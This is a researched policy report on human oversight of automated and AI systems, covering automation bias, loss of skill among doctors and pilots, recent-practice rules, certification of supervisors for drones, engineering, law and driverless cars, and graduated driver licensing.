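Explanations have not reliably helped checkers notice the AI's mistakes. Written reasons made Chen and colleagues' participants more likely to follow wrong advice and slower to decide. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, richer explanations changed how often people followed the AI but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI, may be more useful to beginners. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six radiologists read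 200 mammograms, and researchers had altered 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The less experienced readers benefited more from the heatmaps, but a study of six readers is weak evidence.

Structured criticism gives the checker specific points to examine. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gave non-experts AI-written lists of questions to research before they judged an AI's answer. When the answer was wrong, subject experts thought that at least one item on each list would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer. But they often thought this of fewer than half of the six items, and a non-expert may not know which ones to pursue. Everett and colleagues' comparison of the doctor's and the AI's reasoning worked better, though its users already had medical training.

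A second model could also review the first one's work. If it caught 60% of errors independently of the human checker in the example, 8 of the 50 errors would escape both, instead of 20. If it missed the same errors as the checker, it would add nothing. That independence is easily lost, for example when one reviewer sees the other's answers. When Everett and colleagues' AI saw the doctor's answers before giving its own, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of the cases sampled, compared with 3% when it answered first. Two models that learned from similar data may also miss the same errors. Pairing a person with a model has an advantage here, because analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that they tend to make different kinds of error, at least on written cases.

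A simple way to protect that independence is to have the checker record an opinion before seeing the machine's, as the six-radiologist study recommends. This takes up much of the time the machine was supposed to save, and it works only if the checker can form an opinion without the machine.

Designers can also change which errors the checker faces. *Automation bias in action* (2026) concludes that developers should consider the harm from missed cancers when deciding how readily the AI marks an image. More markings would mean fewer unmarked cancers but more false alarms, and readers in the eye-tracking study already took 34 seconds on images with four or more markings, compared with 25 on images with none. A machine can also decline to answer when it is unsure. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) suggests that this might make experts more willing to accept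 the advice it does give. The machine then does some of the referring, but it still passes on the errors it makes confidently.

Checkable proofs reduce the need for expertise the most. In 1998 the mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Referees spent years on it and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a team that rewrote the proof so that a computer could check every step, finishing in 2014. Someone who cannot follow the argument can now run the check and get the same result as a leading mathematician who runs it.

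An expert still has to confirm that the statement the computer checked is the one people care about. The same applies to software, where a program may pass every test and still do something the customer did not want. Most medical and legal work has no complete formal check, though a computer can verify parts of it, such as whether a dose is within the approved range or whether a cited case exists. A clerk could handle those parts without a professional licence. But a patient with an unusual kidney condition may need a dose outside the range, and deciding that still takes a doctor's knowledge or a machine good enough to replace it.

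## Keeping skills that are no longer practised

A licence records that its holder could do the work on the day of the exam. If a machine then takes over the work, the holder's skill may fade while the licence remains valid, and people who train alongside the machine may never acquire the skill. This matters wherever people need that skill to take over from the machine or check its work.

### Polish endoscopists without their AI

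During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these unaided examinations with those from the three months before the AI arrived. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

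Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning, found no other direct study of whether using AI weakens clinicians' unaided performance.

But AI may not have caused the fall. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, and Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through. The suspension let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex do not capture. The rate also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could happen if their earlier rates had been high by chance. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical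 AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Another reason for doubt is that the examinations done with AI had a detection rate of 25.3%, also below the 28.4% from before the AI arrived. Earlier trials had found that AI raises the rate by about eight percentage points, so a change in the patients may explain part of the fall. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that those trials exaggerated AI's benefit, because exposure to AI had already made the doctors in them worse at unaided examinations.

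A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
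|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. The trial could have missed a small loss, since three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced group was also gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a decline.

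Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The fall among the Polish doctors, if AI caused it, may therefore be temporary. Doctors who are used to the software's markings may search less carefully on days without it, but become careful again once it is gone for good. A re-examination might miss this, because doctors who know they are being tested will probably search carefully.

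### What airline pilots remember and forget

Pilots have long worked with automation. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls. They lost much more of their ability to recall procedures, keep track of the aircraft's position and recognise abnormal situations.

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether the same happens to pilots who keep flying but leave much of the work to automation. The researchers put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various systems. The pilots could still fly by hand. When they flew the arrival phase without the autopilot or its on-screen guidance, they strayed off course in only 1 of 48 assignments, although just two of them ever practised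 flying that way.

Navigating without the flight computer was harder, particularly when the pilots had to work out what came next:

| Task without the flight computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune a navigation beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Set the final course towards the runway | 4 of 16 |
| Identify the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 |
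| Fly the published heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one of the 16 pilots completed the whole exercise without an error. All of them had learned this kind of navigation in training, but none still practised it.

The researchers also blocked the airspeed sensors, the same kind of failure that preceded the Air France 447 crash. All the pilots said something was wrong, but 15 of the 16 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off. Half of them set it off at least four times.

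Casner and colleagues had no record of how well these pilots had navigated years earlier, so we can't tell how much skill each had lost. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often during the flight made more navigation errors. This might mean that following the automation closely preserves the skill, or that inattentive people navigate badly with or without automation.

### Learning with AI and working alone

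Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that people acquire expertise by immersing themselves in the work, and that this expertise determines whether AI helps them on hard problems. Newcomers may miss that immersion if AI does the work for them. In several recent trials, people learned with or without AI and were then tested without it.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks using a code library they had never seen. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz immediately afterwards, without AI, the group that had used the assistant averaged 50% and the unaided group 67%, according to InfoQ (2026). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is what someone checking AI's work has to do. The unaided group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

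Results varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so more motivated learners may have been more likely to ask only about concepts.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand secondary-school pupils in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores in a later exam without AI by 17%. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave 667 people fraction problems, let about half of them use GPT-5 and then took it away. The researchers concluded that AI assistance made people less persistent and worse at working on their own.

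Other trials found that AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who weren't on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later, though this second gain was less certain. Most used the AI to explain concepts. The few who had it write for them submitted much better essays than students without AI, but had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later.

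In a trial with about 100 law students, those who used AI to summarise legal materials also did better on a later analysis without it, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. The researchers suggest that AI gave them a stronger foundation for the later task. If so, the students may have had better material to work from without becoming better at legal reasoning.

These results conflict less when we consider which part of the work the learner still did. A student who asks AI for an explanation still has to understand the topic, but one who pastes in its answer skips the practice. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that steered some learners towards using AI as a tutor or taking notes while using it. In four of the six, this raised later test scores.

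Most of these trials lasted minutes or weeks, while a profession takes years to learn. The trial closest to professional practice followed 133 patent lawyers for three months. According to The Signal, a newsletter, lawyers who had been given AI did better on average than the others in a final test without it. Most of this advantage came from senior lawyers, while junior lawyers had both more good results and more poor ones. AI may therefore strengthen existing expertise more reliably than it builds expertise in beginners. No trial here followed beginners through to a professional qualification, so the fear that they will never learn to check AI's work is plausible but unproven.

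### A recent-experience rule for pilots

Aviation has long treated a licence as insufficient without recent practice. American private pilots who fly on instruments, for example through cloud, must meet a standard in section 61.57 of the federal aviation regulations:

- Within the previous six calendar months, the pilot must have flown six instrument approaches to a runway, practised holding patterns, and followed courses using electronic navigation equipment.
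- The pilot may do these tasks in an approved simulator.
- A pilot who falls behind can regain the privilege by completing the missing tasks. After a further six months, the pilot must instead pass a proficiency check with an examiner or authorised instructor.

The rules for flying by sight are looser than those for flying by instruments. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still take off alone, but needs three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to carry passengers. Casner and colleagues note that the stricter rules apply to the kind of flying that depends more on the mental skills that fade fastest.

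This kind of rule works best against inactivity, but people who use automation can stay active without practising the skills it replaces. The pilots in the simulator study had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, so they would have passed any ordinary test of recent experience. Section 61.57 specifies tasks as well as a period, which is better than counting hours, but it does not specify how much of each approach the pilot must fly by hand. A recency rule for users of AI would have to count work done without AI.

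### Practice, tests and delayed access

Regular work without the machine may not be enough either. The Polish doctors did nearly half their examinations without AI after it arrived, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, alternating between days with and without it did not prevent it. Practice also has to include the part of the task that the machine has taken over. Eleven of the 16 pilots sometimes turned off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but left on the display that showed them how to move the controls. Casner and colleagues doubt that this maintains pilots' instrument-scanning skills.

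Simulators can produce failures that are too rare or dangerous to practise in real work. But the seven pilots who had at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline training handled the simulated failures no better than the rest. The researchers suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. This supports what French investigators recommended after Air France 447, which was training that takes pilots by surprise. Cheaper computer-based simulators may be good enough for practising navigation and diagnosis, which depend little on the feel of the controls.

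Re-examination measures the skill directly, and nuclear operators with individual licences already face it at least every 24 months. The alternative is to monitor results on days without AI, which would also reveal a lack of effort. However, a standard calculation shows that a clinic would need more than 800 unaided examinations by a single doctor before, and another 800 after, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. An exam can use far fewer because the examiner knows the answers and can include many difficult cases. A regulator could test individuals and monitor the results of whole clinics.

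Training could also delay access to AI until learners can supervise it. A trainee radiologist might read scans alone, then look for errors that an instructor has planted in an AI's readings, and use the AI with patients only after finding enough of them. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026) proposes a staged curriculum that would teach software engineers to delegate work to AI and verify the results. The proposal is conceptual, and none of the trials described here tested such a sequence. The results for senior patent lawyers give the sequence some indirect support, since those lawyers had learned their profession before they were given the AI.

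Delaying trainees' access to AI is meant to make them better doctors later, but it may harm patients in the meantime. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in about eight more patients per hundred when they used AI. A hospital could avoid some of that harm by having trainees record their own findings before they see the AI's.

### When to let a skill go

Time spent preserving an old skill can't be spent on something else. Few people would want accountants to spend a week each year adding columns by hand, for example. Alenezi writes that education devoted to producing work unaided prepares students for "a shrinking slice of professional activity", although he also thinks that nobody can supervise work they do not understand.

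The break-even test can help here if u is the failure rate of people who are out of practice, q is the failure rate of people who have kept practising, and C is the yearly cost of practice. Suppose a clinic's AI reads 10,000 scans a year and is unavailable for 50 of them. Doctors who are out of practice make a serious mistake on 20% of those scans and practised doctors on 10%, so keeping up the skill prevents five serious mistakes a year. If the practice costs $500,000 a year, the clinic pays $100,000 for each mistake prevented. If the clinic can postpone the 50 scans until the AI is working again, the practice prevents no mistakes.

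The argument for letting a skill lapse is strongest when the work can wait or another machine can take over. It is much weaker for an aircraft in flight. It also fails if doctors use the same skill to check the other 9,950 scans, unless the machine has become so accurate that their corrections no longer improve its results.

Even where a skill is still needed, not everyone needs to keep it. A hospital network could keep a few radiologists in practice and send them the difficult cases, which would cost less than retraining everybody and would give those radiologists more experience. But they could not cope if a fault disabled the AI in every hospital at once. Regulators should err towards keeping a skill a little too long, because a profession can stop practising a skill within a year but may need many years to train new experts, especially after the last people able to teach them have retired.

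## What supervisory certification asks for

A hospital with only a few practising radiologists still needs people to oversee its AI from day to day, and someone has to decide who is fit to do it. Several bodies of law already define who is qualified to supervise work done by other people or machines. They differ most on whether an official should test the supervisor or leave that to the employer.

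### The proposed American drone rule

Commercial drone pilots in the United States now work mainly under rules called Part 107. They must pass a knowledge test and, unless they have a waiver, keep the drone in sight. Nobody may pilot more than one drone at a time (*14 C.F.R. § 107.35*).

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, which would allow largely automated drones to fly routinely beyond the operator's sight. The drones could weigh up to 1,320 pounds with their load and would have to stay at or below 400 feet, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. The agency sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026, but its contents were not public at the time, according to *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026). The rule was still under review on 3 December, four days before a deadline set by Congress, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline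 for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). The final rule may differ from the proposal.

Under the proposal, a company would appoint an operations supervisor instead of a pilot. The supervisor would be responsible for the safety of all the company's flights and for training its staff. Flight coordinators would watch the drones and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot certificate or, according to DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025), an FAA medical certificate. A company could operate without coordinators if the drone's manufacturer decided the aircraft did not need one and the FAA agreed.

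The company would judge whether its own staff were competent. A supervisor could qualify through training, experience or expertise. A coordinator would need five hours' experience operating the specific model within the past 12 months, overseen by someone already qualified. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) lists speed and altitude limits, equipment requirements and flight over people among the subjects staff would have to study.

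How much of this training the FAA would see depends on the type of approval. Companies with larger or riskier operations would need a certificate and would have to submit a training programme with their application. The FAA's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) does not list a training programme among the documents required for the simpler approval, a permit, although a delivery company could operate up to 100 drones under a permit.

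The Transportation Security Administration would still check each person's background. It could search a watchlist, check immigration status and use fingerprints to look for a criminal record. A coordinator could therefore start work after a federal background check but without a federal examiner asking them what to do when a drone loses its radio link.

The FAA, quoted by DroneXL, argues that the pilot's role shrinks as drones become more autonomous, so responsibility should move from individuals to organisations. The agency says Part 107 needs a knowledge test because many people who fly under it are hobbyists who may not know the airspace rules. But Part 108 would also let hobbyists fly drones out of sight, and Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* notes that they would need neither an operations supervisor nor the five hours' experience. They could fly only one drone of up to 55 pounds,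 within 10 nautical miles, which limits the harm they could do but doesn't make them more likely to know the rules.

### Is five hours enough?

The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of American transport unions that represents airline pilots among others, thinks the five-hour requirement is far too low. Its *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing “Beyond Visual Line of Sight”* (2025) contrasts this with the minimum of 25 hours on paying flights with a check pilot that the federation says other commercial operators require. The five hours could all be training flights. The unions also want regular proficiency checks and a licence for remote pilots, because they believe much of a pilot's responsibility stays with the person on the ground.

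Neither side offers evidence of how well people supervise drones after five or 25 hours. The higher figure comes from jobs in which people fly the aircraft, and the unions' members have an interest in keeping drone work within their profession. But the FAA itself asked the public whether five hours was enough.

Counting hours may be the wrong way to certify supervisors. Suppose a delivery takes ten minutes and a drone needs human help on one flight in 1,000. A trainee who watches one drone at a time sees 30 flights in five hours and has about a 3% chance of seeing one that needs help. After 25 hours the chance is about 14%. An hour of simulated failures would teach the trainee more about intervening than 25 hours of watching.

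Training is also of limited use if coordinators can do little in an emergency. Part 108 would ban joysticks and similar manual controls, leaving coordinators with simple commands such as a change of speed, altitude or heading. Industry groups objected that this rules out traditional piloting, according to DLA Piper (2025). A contributor to *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here*, in Commercial UAV News, agrees with the FAA, arguing that a pilot faced with thousands of fast-moving objects on a screen would only delay decisions. Under MOSAIC, the FAA also relies on automation to keep small helicopters under control, but it kept the flight hours and the practical test.

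### How many drones per person

Part 108 would replace the limit of one drone per person with a rule that no company may give a coordinator more drones than that person can manage safely in both normal and emergency conditions. The manufacturer would state a ratio of drones to coordinators in its operating instructions, and the FAA would consider proposals to fly several drones case by case. Pilot Institute also describes working limits of 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours' continuous rest and a day off each week.

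The words "and emergency" matter a great deal because a ratio of machines to supervisors based on average workload can look safe until many machines need help at once. Suppose a coordinator watches 20 drones and each needs 90 seconds of attention an hour. That takes 30 minutes, or half of each hour. But if a storm hits and all 20 need help at once, the last one waits more than 28 minutes. Waymo's remote staff had this problem in the San Francisco blackout.

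A manufacturer also has a commercial reason to state a high ratio, since a drone that needs fewer staff is cheaper to run. The FAA could test the ratio by simulating a shared failure, such as a lost network, and measuring how long the last drone waits, though it may not have the staff to do so. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, supports the rule but warns against allowing routine flights without enough inspectors or enforcement powers. That warning is particularly important when companies certify their own supervisors, because inspection is then the main way to discover poor training.

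### Engineers and drawings they did not make

American engineering boards take nearly the opposite approach. Professional engineers may seal drawings that junior staff produced only if they were in "responsible charge" of the work. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying, which writes a model law for the states, defines this as direct control and personal supervision. The engineer normally needs an accredited degree, several years' experience and passes in two exams. The state board can revoke the licence. The model law doesn't limit how many projects or staff an engineer may supervise.

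The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that an engineer who only reviews finished drawings, without taking part in the design, has not been in responsible charge, because finished drawings don't show which alternatives the designers rejected or what they assumed.

A board can hold an engineer responsible for work he sealed, even if he delegated it. In 1981, two walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The original design hung both walkways from the same long rods. The steel fabricator's drawings replaced each rod with two shorter ones, which doubled the load on the upper walkway's connections. The engineering firm approved those drawings. Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and of Jack Gillum, who had delegated the detailed work but whose seal was on the structural plans.

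This standard would be hard to apply to an AI system that produces a complete design in minutes. The engineer could still set the loads, choose between alternatives and recalculate the critical connections. But if direct control means taking part in every decision, the engineer would lose most of the time the system saved.

### Lawyers and unauthorised staff

One of the American Bar Association's model rules requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the people who assist them behave as a lawyer should. In 2012 the association changed the rule's title from "nonlawyer assistants" to "nonlawyer assistance", and in 2024 it advised lawyers that their supervisory duties extend to generative AI. Bar exams test knowledge of the law but not the ability to supervise.

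In *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, the High Court in England held in September 2025 that employees who are not authorised to conduct litigation may support an authorised lawyer but may not conduct it themselves, however well they are supervised. A law firm was claiming unpaid fees from two people, and an unauthorised employee of another firm ran the case. Many firms relied on unauthorised staff to conduct litigation under supervision.

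The Court of Appeal accepted in March 2026 that unauthorised staff may do the work on behalf of an authorised lawyer, provided that the lawyer properly directs and supervises them and remains responsible for it. The High Court's approach would have allowed only licence holders to do the work.

The case concerned people, and a court might not treat software as a lawyer's delegate in the same way. Still, the Court of Appeal's approach is the easier one to extend to AI. Its weakness is that one lawyer could nominally supervise hundreds of cases, because there is no fixed number beyond which supervision stops being real.

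### Supervisors of driverless vehicles

Germany has the most specific requirements for supervising a driverless vehicle. Its 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a "technical supervisor" who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres it proposes when it cannot continue by itself. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly, because the vehicle must be able to reach a safe state without help.

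An ordinance that followed in 2022 required supervisors to have an engineering or technician's qualification in a relevant field, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence for the class of vehicle they supervise. The law does not fix the number of vehicles per supervisor. After a crash, the vehicle's keeper is liable to the victims whoever was at fault, and must also insure the supervisor against claims.

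Requiring both a technical qualification and a driving licence looks excessive for someone who mostly approves detours around parked lorries. An engineer may understand a sensor fault better, but that helps only if the supervisor has the time and data to diagnose it. Germany could keep one engineer on call for such faults, much as Part 53 requires nuclear plants to have access to an engineering expert who need not be on site.

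American companies use remote assistance staff for similar work. Waymo's staff respond to requests for help from its cars and suggest what the cars might do, but the company says the staff do not drive them. In February 2026 its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that some of these staff work in the Philippines, which Senator Edward Markey criticised. Waymo later told Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars.

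Whether these assistants should hold a driving licence depends on what they do. California's 2018 testing rules required a "remote operator" to have the right class of licence for the vehicle, which makes sense for anyone who may have to drive it. An assistant who tells the car whether a lane is closed needs to understand American road signs and judge a scene from camera images. A road test in Manila covers neither skill, and one in Los Angeles covers only the signs. A short exam using recorded scenes from the city where the car drives would test both, wherever the assistant lives.

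Distance matters more for accountability. A Californian regulator can't easily interview or penalise a remote assistant in the Philippines, but it can act against Waymo's permit. That is a reason to make the company answer for its assistants' mistakes and require it to record the car's requests and the assistants' replies.

### The EU's general duty of oversight

The European Union's AI Act covers far more kinds of work. Organisations that use "high-risk" AI, for example to select job applicants or assess people for credit, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Developers must design the system so that an overseer can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard its output and stop it.

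The Act does not specify what competence an overseer needs. It requires no exam or minimum training, and sets no general limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. An employer could meet the wording with a course that lasts an afternoon or a year. The Act's most concrete staffing rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The organisation using the AI, not the overseer, faces the fine for breaking these duties.

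This vagueness is defensible because someone who oversees a recruitment tool needs different knowledge from someone who oversees a medical device. Technical standards and regulators' guidance could fill in the detail for each. Standards bodies and regulators have more time to write them because the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products such as machinery will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

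### What the rules have in common

Four requirements recur, though no set of rules spells out all of them equally well.

| Supervisor | Knowledge of the system's limits | Power to stop the work | Workload limit | Knowledge of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight coordinator (proposed) | Training and five hours on the model | Simple commands only | Manufacturer's ratio, plus limits on hours | Company training, no official exam |
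| Professional engineer | Not specified for software | Can refuse to seal | No number | Degree, experience and exams |
| Supervising lawyer | Not specified for software | Can take over or withdraw work | No number | Legal qualification |
| German technical supervisor | Manufacturer's training | Can switch the vehicle off | No number | Technical qualification and driving licence |
| Overseer under the EU AI Act | Required, but no set training | Can override or stop the system | No number | "Necessary competence" |

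The older professions test knowledge of the field thoroughly and hardly mention the AI tool, while the newer rules do the reverse. This difference is mostly due to custom. Engineering boards wrote their rules when junior engineers did the work, and senior engineers had once made the same typical mistakes themselves. An AI system's mistakes may be quite different, so experience training juniors may not help much in finding them.

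There is some evidence that supervisors need knowledge of the field, but it is uneven. In the mammography experiment, the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions far better than beginners, though they still followed many of them. This supports requiring some expertise where the supervisor has to judge the substance of the work, but it doesn't justify requiring any particular number of years' experience, or a full professional licence for someone who only has to recognise when to call an expert.

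A course on the system's limits is sensible but may achieve little on its own. The doctors misled by faulty ChatGPT advice had just completed 20 hours of AI training. Feedback on real mistakes worked better in experiments, but none of the rules in the table clearly requires it. A drone company could replay each month's interventions to its coordinators and show them which were unnecessary or too late.

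Supervisors need the power to stop the machine, because one who notices a fault but can't act on it prevents nothing. The case for this requirement rests more on logic than on experiments. Supervisors also have to be able to use the power in practice. A coordinator whose manager complains about every cancelled delivery will hesitate to cancel one, even with the button within reach.

Workload limits have good support in principle, because tired or overloaded people miss things, but the specific numbers are less well supported. Fourteen hours is a long time to watch a screen on which almost nothing happens, and people's attention to rare events can fade within the first hour. Regulators would do better to set the limit by planting test faults during a shift and recording when coordinators begin to miss them.

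### A supervisor who takes the blame

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described how a person with little control over an automated system can get most of the blame when it fails. She called this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, though here the person protects the technology and its makers.

The death of Elaine Herzberg is the best-known example in driving. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but its software did not correctly predict her path. The company had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed Vasquez's inattention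 but also criticised Uber's safety culture and poor oversight of its drivers. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Vasquez had real control, since an attentive driver could probably have braked in time. Critics say that Uber gave one person a monotonous job that people are known to do badly, and that prosecutors then charged only that person. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy at the University of Michigan, argued this more broadly in 2022 after examining 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty systems look safer than they are.

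Part 108's operations supervisor could end up in a similar position. The FAA describes this person as "the final authority as to the safe and secure operation" of every drone. Yet the manufacturer designs the automation and sets the ratio of drones to coordinators, and someone else in the company may control the staffing budget. The supervisor would not bear the legal penalty alone, because the FAA could suspend the company's approval, but the supervisor is still the obvious person for the company to dismiss.

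Naming someone can also protect the public. An engineer who could lose a licence has a strong reason to refuse to seal a bad design, and the employer cannot simply turn to another engineer, who would face the same risk. A drone supervisor has no licence to lose and could be easier to pressure or replace. If the final rule still requires no certificate for the post, the FAA could give supervisors some of the same independence by letting them ground the fleet without a manager's consent and requiring the company to report any dismissal that follows.

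## Graduated licensing: what staged privileges achieved for young drivers

Most rules for supervisors give people full authority on the day they qualify. Driving is one of the few activities where the law grants authority in stages, and researchers have measured the results for decades using police crash records.

### Three stages and two reasons for them

Graduated licensing usually has three stages. A learner may drive only with an adult in the car, often for at least six months. In the restricted stage, new drivers may drive without an adult, but the rules ban driving late at night, carrying several young passengers, or both. A full licence removes those limits. The first American programme began in 1996, and every state now has some version.

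The stages serve two separate purposes. They let beginners, who learn to drive by driving, practise where mistakes do the least harm. About 75% of young novices' crashes result from driver error, particularly in detecting and responding to hazards, according to Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2024), in *Variation in Young Driver Training Requirements by State*. The stages also make teenagers wait, which may help because teenagers mature. A 30-year-old beginner needs the stages if the problem is inexperience, but not if it is immaturity. Most American states let beginners skip them from the age of 18.

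*Examining the Safety Implications of Later Licensure* (Foss, Masten and Martell, 2014) followed more than 1.6 million new drivers in California and North Carolina for up to three years after they first drove alone. The table covers the Californians who got their licences after graduated licensing began and shows how many had crashed.

| Age when licensed | Crashed within 6 months | Crashed within 3 years |
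|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6% | 30.8% |
| 18 | 8.3% | 29.2% |
| 19 | 6.7% | 25.5% |
| 21–24 | 4.8% | 19.8% |
| 25–54 | 3.1% | 15.2% |

Everyone in the table started with no experience of driving alone, yet the 16-year-olds were more than twice as likely as people over 25 to crash in the first six months. Crash rates in every age group were highest at the start and then fell, so inexperience mattered too.

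Maturity may not be the only reason older beginners crash less. They may also have less access to a car or be more nervous about driving. Foss and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that 16-year-olds made to wait until 19 would crash as rarely as people who chose to wait.

### Fewer deaths at 16, more at 18

In 2011 Scott Masten, Robert Foss and Stephen Marshall published a study of fatal crashes among drivers aged 16 to 19 in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. They compared periods with and without graduated licensing, and adjusted for other traffic laws, unemployment and adult drivers' fatal crashes. Programmes that restricted both night driving and passengers were associated with 26% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-old drivers but 12% more among 18-year-olds, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Licensing programs reduce deaths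 among youngest drivers* (2011).

In total, the researchers linked graduated licensing to 1,348 fewer fatal crashes at 16 and 1,086 more at 18. The percentage increase at 18 was smaller than the decrease at 16, but it offset most of the gain because 18-year-olds had about 46 fatal crashes a year per 100,000 people, compared with 28 for 16-year-olds. Across all four ages, strong programmes were associated with a 3% reduction, which could easily have been due to chance.

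Masten (2011) was more positive about the overall effect in the dissertation behind the study, *National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems and Graduated Driver Licensing Program Core Components*. Masten estimated that special licensing systems for teenagers had prevented a net 544 drivers aged 16 to 19 from being in fatal crashes over 12 years, but warned that the method probably favoured the programmes because fatal crash rates were falling anyway. The evidence for fewer deaths at 16 is therefore much stronger than for fewer deaths among teenagers overall.

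The dissertation also compared the parts of each programme. The largest net reductions were associated with a learner period of 9 to 12 months, a night restriction from 11 pm and a limit of one teenage passenger for at least six months. A required number of supervised driving hours was the only part not associated with a net reduction in any version.

Masten's result is about the legal requirement, and it doesn't show that practice is useless, because many families may not do the required hours. Ohio requires 50, but its traffic safety office believes many teenagers do far fewer with their parents, according to the Ohio Department of Education and Workforce's *Governor DeWine launches safe driving campaign for parents and teens* (2025). We would need records of actual driving to learn what practice achieves.

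### Why did deaths rise at 18?

Researchers have considered several explanations for the increase. Some teenagers may wait until 18 to avoid the rules, and start driving with no supervised period. Those who go through the stages may have driven less alone, at night or with friends by 18, and so face those risks later. The mix of drivers may also have changed. If the people who now start at 18 are poorer and drive older cars, for example, fatal crashes at that age could rise even if nobody drives worse.

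There is little evidence that many teenagers delay getting a licence to avoid the rules for younger drivers. Tefft, Williams and Grabowski surveyed 1,039 young Americans for *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* (2014), and 54% had got a licence before turning 18. The others most often gave practical reasons for the delay, such as having no car, being able to get around without one, and the cost. Fewer than one in four said that the special requirements or restrictions for younger drivers were an important reason. Those who did were hardly more likely to get a licence before 19 than the others who had delayed (32% compared with 30%), although people trying to avoid the rules would have had good reason to apply soon after turning 18.
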